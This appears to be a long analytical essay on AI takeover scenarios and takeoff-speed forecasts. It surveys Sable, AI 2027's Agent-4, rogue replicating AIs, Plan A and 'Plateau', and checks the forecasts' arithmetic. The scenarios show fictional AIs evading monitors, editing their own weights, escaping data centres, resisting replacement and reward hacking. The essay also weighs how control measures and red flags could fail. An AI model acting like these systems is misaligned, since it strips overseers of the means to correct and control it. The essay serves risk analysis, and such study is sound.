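While the alarms stay silent, Sable works out that it wants more skills, can change its own weights to get them, and can get round its trained reluctance to break out of the data centre. It takes over the world in the following months.

Alex gets past its overseers by learning from penalties what people can catch. Sable's thoughts stop setting off the alarms because it has become better at thinking, which would happen even if it had no wish to hide anything. One commenter thought this might happen even if the model's thoughts were in readable English. If a model that has always been earnest starts using sarcasm, a humourless overseer can read every word and still miss the meaning.

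### What Galvanic could have noticed

It is hard to say when Sable's aims diverge. Clara Collier, the reviewer, described Sable in her comments on the thread as waking up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter disagreed, and the text supports him on the desire. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Sable's new thoughts are not really unprecedented, since people had spotted AI models thinking about how to avoid retraining as far back as 2024. The commenter thought earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same idea but weren't clever enough to act on it. On this reading, Sable was misaligned well before that night, when it gained a plan that could work and thoughts that the alarms didn't detect.

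Galvanic therefore had red flags, but they came from weaker models that its safeguards had contained. Collier points out that these successes make the company complacent. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that with more thorough monitoring, Galvanic might have caught Sable too and stopped the run. They expect that another company with fewer safeguards would then have gone ahead. In another branch, Galvanic tells the government and caution prevails for a while, but foreign spies steal a copy, which more reckless people then run.

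The story has no long series of increasingly serious failures because several technical advances arrive together in one large run. The commenter who defended the book thought this only a little unusual. By his count, OpenAI had combined about three major advances in a single generation when it went from GPT-4.5 to its first reasoning model, o1. He guessed that those advances had first worked together in a run of several weeks with minimal supervision. He still expected real progress to be somewhat smoother, and put the story at roughly the 80th percentile for strangeness.

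### Would weaker models fail first?

Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (2025), raises the objection that reviewers made most often. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from their mistakes. Collier answers that if AI improves gradually, even if fairly quickly, people will get more than one attempt, because weaker models will fail in survivable ways and developers will learn from those failures. She complains that the book's conclusion depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book covers in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. According to Collier, Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on such a leap.

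In the comments, she also asked why the lessons from earlier models would be useless for containing Sable if its behaviour is only a stronger version of theirs. She disputed that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can suddenly take over the world. She expected a wide range of intelligence in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and thought that what happens in that range depends on how people respond. She preferred AI 2027 because the people in it fail through believable human errors and could have done otherwise.

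Max Harms, who did not write the book, replied for MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agreed that developers are already noticing a steady trickle of red flags and that studying weak models is useful, but he argued that what they learn will be insufficient. He compared a superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, but they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a miss kills everyone. Likewise, people learn something when a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, but they have not practised on an AI that could have succeeded.

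Harms also gave a reason why the lessons might not carry over. An AI too weak to take over has little use for thoughts about doing so, so it may not have them. The first model strong enough to take over might then be the first to put serious effort into scheming, and nobody would have had practice catching it in earlier models. He called this a hard question and did not base his argument on it.

The philosopher Will MacAskill was another critic. His review also accused the book of relying on a jump in capability, a criticism Zvi Mowshowitz thought was wrong, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MacAskill later disputed Harms's distinction in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked how anyone can be so confident that the work will be insufficient, when it may include help from AIs about as capable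 as people and extra time that developers gain by controlling those AIs or making deals with them. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1 to 10 per cent. A reader replied that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect the work to be enough.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who liked much of the book, also disagrees with it here. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he writes that there will be several opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives, and that most effort should go toward using them. Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers but, as Collier notes, was much less certain of its main premise.

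Critics and defenders disagree less than their exchange suggests about whether visible failures come first. Harms accepts that they do, and Yudkowsky and Soares put some into Sable's past. They argue that useful lessons will be scarce, and gradual progress alone does not refute that. But they claim near certainty, which requires every important lesson to fail at the decisive step. The Portuguese example is not enough to support that claim. It shows that a safeguard can fail in a setting its designers forgot, but also that users found the gap while the models were still too weak to do much with it.

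Some lessons should carry over to a stronger model better than others. If developers find that a certain reward makes weak models lie, they can remove it before they train the next model, which helps whether or not they can catch that model lying. A detector tuned on clumsy liars is more likely to fail, because Alex could learn to avoid it and Sable could outgrow it without trying.

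## Scenarios with a longer or more visible warning period

Galvanic has one night to notice that Sable has changed. In other scenarios, people have months or years, either because AI systems misbehave in public or because governments slow development. People in these scenarios see far more warning signs, but many of the signs are weak evidence about whether the most advanced model is misaligned.

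### Rogue AIs in public view

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), by Alvin Ånestrand, is a variant of AI 2027 that branches off in mid-2026. Ånestrand calls an AI rogue if it copies itself from one computer to another without human oversight. The first model able to do this appears early in 2026, and the first wave of rogue AIs follows about six months later, when a sufficiently capable model becomes free to download. Some people run the model carelessly, while others deliberately release copies with starting funds in cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply.

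In Ånestrand's scenario, about 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026. Of these, 70 per cent earn money, 20 per cent fight cyberwars for states, 7 per cent pursue miscellaneous aims and 3 per cent try to do harm. Governments could eliminate them only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they target the most harmful copies first. The public panics briefly when news outlets suggest that the copies might improve themselves, but experts point out that the copies don't have enough computing power to get far.

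By April 2027 there are about a million rogue AIs. They run scams and attack power grids, water plants and disaster relief operations, the last of which human hackers usually leave alone. Some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people. A movement for AI rights includes a few million human activists and several hundred thousand rogue AIs. In polls, 20 per cent of people say AIs should have legal rights.

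Ånestrand doesn't think all this would change American opinion very much at first. OpenBrain's net approval rating in April is −32 per cent, compared with −28 per cent in AI 2027, and 8 per cent of Americans call AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5 per cent. He told a reader that he had first expected larger effects, but a model as large as Agent-2 needs so much hardware that he couldn't see the rogue population growing beyond a few million. A commenter on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, a post about a similar scenario, agreed that obviously misaligned AIs would probably make people more concerned about alignment.

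OpenBrain responds, but it doesn't become more cautious. After China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, the American government sends out copies of the model to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Some rent cloud computers, and someone at a cloud provider notices the enormous workload, extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2, and rival companies are only two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain now gains much less from secrecy, so it releases the model in April, whereas in AI 2027 it keeps Agent-2 to itself. It also helps governments hunt rogue AIs and takes on defence contracts. Its research doesn't seem to slow down much, since it still has Agent-4 by October.

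The rogue AIs are also poor evidence about OpenBrain's own models. Most of the ones that earn money send it to the people who launched them, so they may be doing what their owners asked. Curious people told some of the destructive 3 per cent, about 3,000 copies in November, to end humanity. The public learns that people misuse AI and that nobody can recall a model once it is out, but none of this would help a safety team decide whether Agent-4's odd test results are false alarms.

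In Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* (2025), Agent-4 discovers OpenBrain's plan to replace it with a safer model, as in the slowdown ending, and escapes openly in October 2027. The escape is proof of misalignment that can't be dismissed as a noisy probe result, but by then OpenBrain has lost control of the model and can't retrain it. The threat pushes America and China into earlier and more genuine cooperation, and the story ends with two politically balanced "half-worlds" that superintelligent AIs oversee under a treaty.

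### Ten extra years

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments gain time before anything like this happens. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks humans will more likely than not lose control if the current race continues, partly because the AIs' work would be too complex for people to understand.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the plan's timetable. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts. The two countries pause all new training runs while inspectors check where the AI chips are. Research restarts in 2030, and for five years models improve within the human range. In 2035, when the models match or surpass top human experts in every field, the countries stop making them more capable. Regulators start to loosen the limits in 2040, and a careful move towards superintelligence begins.

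Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing but isn't listed as a coauthor. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains why the pause comes at this level. Such models could do alignment research, and they would be similar enough to today's models that existing alignment methods might partly work on them. If the methods failed, people could still keep the models inside secure data centres, which he doesn't think would work for a superintelligence.

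Plan A therefore doesn't assume that the models are aligned. Alexander thinks AIs may become gradually less aligned as they get more capable, because they will act more independently, scheme more coherently and generalise in stranger ways. He hopes that models at the level of top experts will be only partway along this path. Overseers would look for misalignment in several ways:

- AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to humans.
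- Models keep reasoning in text that humans can read, because without a race companies have no reason to rush into neuralese.
- Researchers build misaligned models on purpose, in extremely controlled conditions, to see what they do and how well they can hack or manipulate people.
- Developers publish how they train their most advanced models, so that rivals and outside auditors can spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty.

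OpenBrain had only its own Agent-3 to watch Agent-4. Monitors from several companies would raise more independent alarms. However, companies that publish all their methods will probably copy one another, so their monitors may share more blind spots.

Plan A also shifts the burden of proof to developers. In AI 2027, the worried researchers have to persuade a committee to stop using Agent-4. Under Plan A, developers have to give regulators high confidence that going further is safe. If this works, a warning sign is enough to hold development back, even if nobody can prove that the model is misaligned.

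People still spend years relying on models they can't fully trust. The chapter in which alignment becomes a science is set in 2038, three years after the pause begins, and by then safety arguments based on control are reaching their limits. According to Hamamoto, the authors say that even in this success story the plan works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

The delay also can't last for ever. Alexander points out that arms control treaties lapse, that a country might train a dangerous model on hidden chips, and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train one on modest hardware. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing, and a roughly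 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. If the risk of collapse were the same every year from 2030, there would be about a 29 per cent chance of losing the deal before the pause began.

### Would regulators act on a red flag?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A imagined how a warning might reach the people who could act on it. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics tell the American regulator that the company's model seems smarter than they would expect from its test scores. The regulator has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique.

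A month later, interpretability tools suggest that models may be becoming more inclined to scheme, perhaps because of the new technique. The regulator takes another month to reach the President. The President then has to convince other leaders that he would go to war over this score, even though they recently argued about a rising bias score and let it go.

This is the best objection to the claim that more time would help, because Plan A depends on people acting on red flags. The rise in the score might mean nothing, companies already use the technique, and anyone who wants to withdraw it has to persuade everyone else. OpenBrain's safety team was in the same position. The commenter thought governments could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress this way, and preferred destroying advanced chips and the factories that make them.

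The AI Futures Project had already told this commenter that dismantling the chip supply might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, had conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators rather than on transparency alone. If so, it matters even more whether regulators can agree on what a warning means.

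One reader doubted that humans could stay in charge of millions of human-level AIs for ten years. The project replied that Plan A assumes control will work up to about the level of top experts, and that people will then solve alignment adequately within a couple of years. It added that the pause must last longer if alignment takes longer, and must come earlier, at "whichever level is low enough that control works", if control fails sooner. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, called a million digital versions of the mathematician John von Neumann "an apocalyptic event" and didn't think any amount of regulation would be enough.

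Pausing earlier is a sensible response, but first someone has to notice that control is failing. An attempted escape would make this obvious, while a more careful model might produce only a slightly higher scheming score. Researchers could use the deliberately misaligned models to estimate whether a model of a given ability could break out if it tried, without knowing whether the real model wants to. The extra years would therefore probably produce good evidence about what models can do, but evidence about what they want would depend more on whether their reasoning stays readable and honest. Plan A also considers what happens if the checks fail, and Mowshowitz notes that in one of its alternative paths, regulators approve a flawed safety case.

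### The less favourable paths

America could also choose a worse plan in 2029. Hamamoto reports Eli Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if people attempted it from early that year. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
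|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

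Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Even under Plan A, he estimates a 28 per cent chance of a misaligned takeover. The table also suggests that he thinks more than time matters. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, but he gives it a 15-point better chance of avoiding takeover, presumably because a company that cares about safety would use the time differently.

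The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable models. The project told a commenter that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Its main worry is that the agreement to halt would eventually break down and the race would resume.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of ideas by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes Plan C in more detail. A responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Scheming becomes a serious concern once AI roughly triples the pace of research work, but the company keeps improving its models until they can take over AI research and safety work. It then stops improving their general abilities and spends most of its lead trying to make them trustworthy. Finally, it hands them the job of building their successors and making the strategic decisions.

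The roadmap calls a misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan and warns that the company "won't necessarily gain much confidence about the exact level of risk". The company may therefore use up its lead without getting decisive evidence either way from its red flags, and have to hand over anyway because its rivals look more dangerous. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse. They think companies will make their models more capable too quickly and never deliberately decide to hand over, while humans gradually become too slow to follow what is happening.

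### A plateau

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes a slower future in "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI*. Developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress levels off by late 2026, which gives people extra time. Real AI progress did not level off in 2026, so the scenario's dates are wrong, but the failure it describes is real.

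In "Plateau", companies train agents by trial and error and grade the results with automated checkers. For example, a script might check whether an agent has placed the right order in an online shop. Companies soon have AI agents write the checkers too. The agents in training often reward hack, and AI-written checkers are often easier to trick.

People notice the problem because the agents do poorly at real work. A customer who receives the wrong shoes can tell that something went wrong without reading the agent's reasoning. Such failures can show conclusively that the training rewarded the wrong thing, but not that an agent is hiding goals of its own. The agents in this scenario also lose track of long tasks, which makes a long-running plot unlikely.

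"Plateau" has two endings. In the first, a last enormous training run brings only modest gains, AI stocks crash, and people have time to adapt to tools they understand fairly well. Doctors, for example, learn to cross-check what the AI recommends. In the second, the run succeeds and a rival publishes a comparable model with safeguards against misuse. A research collective breaks those safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of cyberattacks. America, the EU and China ban publishing models above a certain size. As in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the public gets a very visible warning, but mainly about people misusing AI.

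## How takeoff speed sets the length of the detection window

In CFG's "Plateau", people get extra time because AI stops improving. In AI 2027, each model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so people have less and less time to study each model. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans at every cognitive task, lasts nine months. OpenBrain's safety team circulates its memo about Agent-4 in September 2027, and Agent-5 is at work by November, which leaves about two months to act on the memo.

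*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, divides takeoff into the steps between four milestones. It assumes that the first milestone, a superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027, and estimates when the other three would follow.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% range) | What overseers can tell around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Starting assumption | Whether Agent-3 lies less or lies better is already unclear |
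| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | Agent-4's anomalies lead to the September memo and the October vote |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | In the race ending, Agent-5 controls what evidence people see |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | Humans have their last plausible chance of control |

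The last chance to prove that Agent-4 is working against the company comes in the two months between the memo and Agent-5, and the length of that period depends on the speed of takeoff. In the slowdown ending, people do prove it. On a strict reading, the detection window closes earlier, in April 2027, when nobody can show that Agent-3 is misaligned. That window opens with Agent-1's first known lies and lasts well over a year, nearly all of it before takeoff, but Agent-3 isn't working against the company.

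The AI Futures Project thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, which would turn the two months into ten months or twelve days. If each round of correction takes three months, ten months would allow about three rounds, and twelve days would be too short for even one.

### From human years to calendar months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. They then divided that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. Because the multiplier grows during each step, they raised it exponentially from its starting value to its final value.

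The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be good enough at everything else to count as a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, it estimates that humans would need about four years to get from one to the other. It puts the multiplier on the speed of AI research at 5 when this step begins and 25 when it ends.

As an illustration, suppose the multiplier grows exponentially as the work gets done, so that it equals 5 × 5^x when a fraction x of the work is complete. A small piece of work, dx, would take humans 48 dx months, and with AI help it takes 48 dx / (5 × 5^x) months. Adding up all the pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

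48 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 4.8 months.

If both multipliers were half as large, 2.5 and 12.5, the step would take about 9.5 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. The illustration gives a higher figure mainly because it ignores the 15 per cent chance of no delay. Including that chance lowers the median human time to about 3.3 years, and the formula then gives 3.9 months. The results are also close at the 90th percentile, where the formula gives about 11 months and the simulation gave 0.95 years, or 11.4 months. The same formula works for the later steps.

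| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 0.16 years |

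So 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The middle row matters most for detection because it covers the climb from Agent-4's level to Agent-5's. Halving its multipliers would give people about seven months instead of three and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland were far less certain about this step than the median suggests, with an 80 per cent range from about two weeks to 56 years.

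### Where the multipliers come from

The estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder starts from the assumption that coding gets about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to work out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which very fast coding would help anyway:

- A company could put all its chips behind its most urgent project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
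- Teams could redesign experiments to need less computing power (1.2 to 2 times).
- AIs could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They also subtracted a little because copies of one model share its blind spots. Together these came to 5.8. They settled on 5 and stressed that it was a guess.

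The forecasters tried three methods of estimating the overall gain from a superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying individual gains, as before, gave 417, which they thought was too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, and they chose 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the figure of 26 by first imagining a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Its chips don't get faster, so a researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work as before. Extrapolating from small informal polls, they estimated that this would reduce the speedup from 30 to about 7, or 22 per cent. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best one, then reduced the result to account for a lack of variety. The figure of 24 started from a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies.

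The calculations that give 26 and 24 both include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. That factor comes from asking eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. If those eight people were wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

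The 19 human years in the middle row also depend heavily on one guess. By definition, the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and a superhuman one is twice the gap between a superhuman one and an AI that matches the company's median researcher, measured in doublings. Suppose humans need ten years of research to reach the median researcher and five more to reach the superhuman one, so that total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. Going twice as far requires total effort to grow by a further factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, so the step takes about 19 more years.

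Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked through a case with ten years instead of five. Effort then has to grow fourfold, from 20 years to 80, so the step takes 60 human years. With the same multipliers, the step would take about 11 months of calendar time instead of 3.6. This change is well within what they considered plausible, and it would give OpenBrain's safety team three times as long.

### Objections to when takeoff starts

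Much of the criticism of AI 2027's numbers concerns the predicted arrival date of the superhuman coder. A later arrival would help by giving people more years with models like Agent-1, whose failures they can still see, but it wouldn't by itself lengthen the time between Agent-4 and Agent-5.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, based one of their two forecasting models on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then finds how long a task an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a 40 to 45 per cent chance that growth would be superexponential, which they modelled by making each doubling take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

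The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in 2025 that this curve had little support and made the abilities of existing models almost irrelevant to the forecast. A calculation supports the objection about existing models. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the curve predicts that models could do tasks of any length by December 2028, whether they could initially do tasks of fifteen minutes or fifteen seconds.

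Lifland and Jurkovic defended the curve by pointing out that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, and that METR's measured doubling time had fallen from about seven months to three and a half, though on few data points. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier models that December, adds that an AI able to beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, so the curve has to shoot upwards eventually. This is a decent argument that the curve bends at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend begins in 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right amount.

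In May 2025, Lifland changed his models in response to feedback. His median for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in the model based on task length, and from 2028 to 2030 in his other model. His overall forecast had been 2030 all along, because he distrusted the models and had added time for mistakes he didn't know about.

One such mistake, found later, affected how much the models assume AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. If the multiplier was going to rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the authors meant it to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 because it didn't subtract 1 from each multiplier before interpolating. This brought the superhuman coder forward by about nine months. A similar mistake would hardly affect takeoff itself, where the multipliers are larger. Halfway between 5 and 25, the intended formula gives 10.8 and the faulty one gives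 11.2.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the supplement, said its forecasters expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the others did. Their overall median was 2033, while Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028. One reason was that they expected more trouble getting AI to work without feedback. On a benchmark, tests show whether the model's code works, but in a real project the model may get only a vague description of what people want. FutureSearch estimated that closing this gap would take 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate, while Lifland estimated 6 months and Jurkovic 3.

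Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and research inside companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can do in the companies' own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI 2027's curve was 111 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 114 times higher than Google's. Estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores were also too high, by 33 and 41 times. Most of the discrepancy is therefore between benchmarks and real work. AI 2027's curve was only about three times higher than the benchmark trend, which is seven or eight months of growth if task length doubles every 4.5 months. But a company needs AI that can do real work before it can automate its research, so the gap is still a good reason to expect automation to start later than benchmarks suggest.

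### Objections to how fast it runs

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, has called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. On this reasoning, a multiplier of 250 is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up originally took less than 0.4 per cent of researchers' time, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if it took less than 0.05 per cent. Waiting for a long training run to finish could easily take more than that.

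Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this argument treats research as a fixed list of tasks. An AI that was much better at choosing experiments would need fewer of them. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and never got faster, better choices could more than double the rate of progress. This answers the strict version of the argument well, but it depends entirely on research taste, the skill of picking experiments and learning the right things from them. They thought AI could become at least a thousand times better at this than the best humans, because skill varies enormously among human researchers and shows no sign of levelling off at the top. That is weak evidence about how far the skill extends beyond humans.

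In 2026 Newman also discussed a figure that seemed to show AI speeding up work only 17 per cent as much as predicted. One of AI 2027's writers objected in the comments that readers might think overall AI progress was 17 per cent as fast as expected, and Newman agreed to edit his post. The figure was low partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

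Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made a different argument based on r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles for each doubling of the total effort that has gone into improving it. Without extra chips, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Even if it began above 1, they expected it to drop before efficiency had risen tenfold.

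Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implied an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose work they drew on, used 2 in his economist-style models in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought such estimates were too low because people usually measure how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old model, which misses abilities that the old method would never have reached. As they put it, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. That is probably right about chess, but nobody knows how often AI research offers such jumps, and the estimate of r depends on it.

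FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. For the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5, they gave one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate. Even their slow estimate for that step (the 90th percentile) was only about two years.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model also predicts a slower takeoff than the old one. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous doubling. In the new model's median case, with research taste as the only thing improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes two months, five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take five and a half months at the old ratio and almost fifteen at the new one.

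Most of this change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The project based the new estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. The new model also included growth in the supply of chips, which offset part of the slowdown. It gave a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, so the project considered AI 2027's pace somewhat less likely than not. This was a much smaller revision than the one it made to its dates.

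In August 2026, the project also began simulating training runs in its forecasting model, because an improved algorithm doesn't help until somebody has trained an AI with it. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The change is partly a concession to arguments like Newman's, since cleverer researchers can shorten the delay from training runs but can't eliminate it.

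### Does a later start mean a slower takeoff?

In the December model, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier, because some of the conditions that make coding AI arrive early also make research taste improve quickly. Doublings sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17 per cent of all simulations, and in 35 per cent of those in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. If critics are right that takeoff starts later, there is therefore some reason to expect more time between models like Agent-4 and Agent-5 too.

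Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then, and the first methods to work would probably waste a lot of it. Researchers could then make large gains just by removing the waste. In that case, people would see clumsy, visible failures for many more years, then have less time to deal with the serious ones.

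### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts for the start of takeoff in 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. It now mostly forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. An Automated Coder is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | When takeoff starts | How fast it runs |
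|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story | About a year to superintelligence |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2031, with Lifland's median settings | 38% chance of matching the earlier median |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) | Slower again, once the model includes training runs |
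| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance of an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028 |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by about as much. Comparing the AI 2027 scenario with actual events suggested a moderate delay relative to the scenario. In February the AI Futures Project calculated that if everything ran at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At that pace, the two months between the memo and Agent-5 would become about three.

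By August the project had found two measures to replace METR's task lengths. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers and, separately, how much the leading AI company earns. Both methods gave dates similar to the old method's. The agreement impressed Kokotajlo, though he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself, and the group acknowledged that existing views might have influenced its choices.

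Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted because the model covers improvements in software but not AI that designs better chips, runs the factories that make them, or automates the wider economy. In December he had given a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60 per cent chance that it would arrive within three years, compared with the model's 26 and 43 per cent. Chip factories take time to build, so including them mostly makes very slow takeoffs less likely and has little effect on the fastest ones. Halstead shortened the slowest takeoffs for the same reason as Lifland, but he also allowed a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays would make the step from Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts take at least six months.

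In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with actual AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. These results are a reason not to add years to a forecast just to seem cautious. They don't test takeoff speed, because AI has not yet taken over AI research.

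### The November 2026 estimates

METR then published the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, after spending eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, up from about 15 before. The newer rate is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other ways of judging the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

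METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Four-fifths of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup came five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup at under 4 per cent. The speedup figure covers all progress, including progress from more chips, so it isn't directly comparable with the multipliers of 5 and 25, which cover only algorithms.

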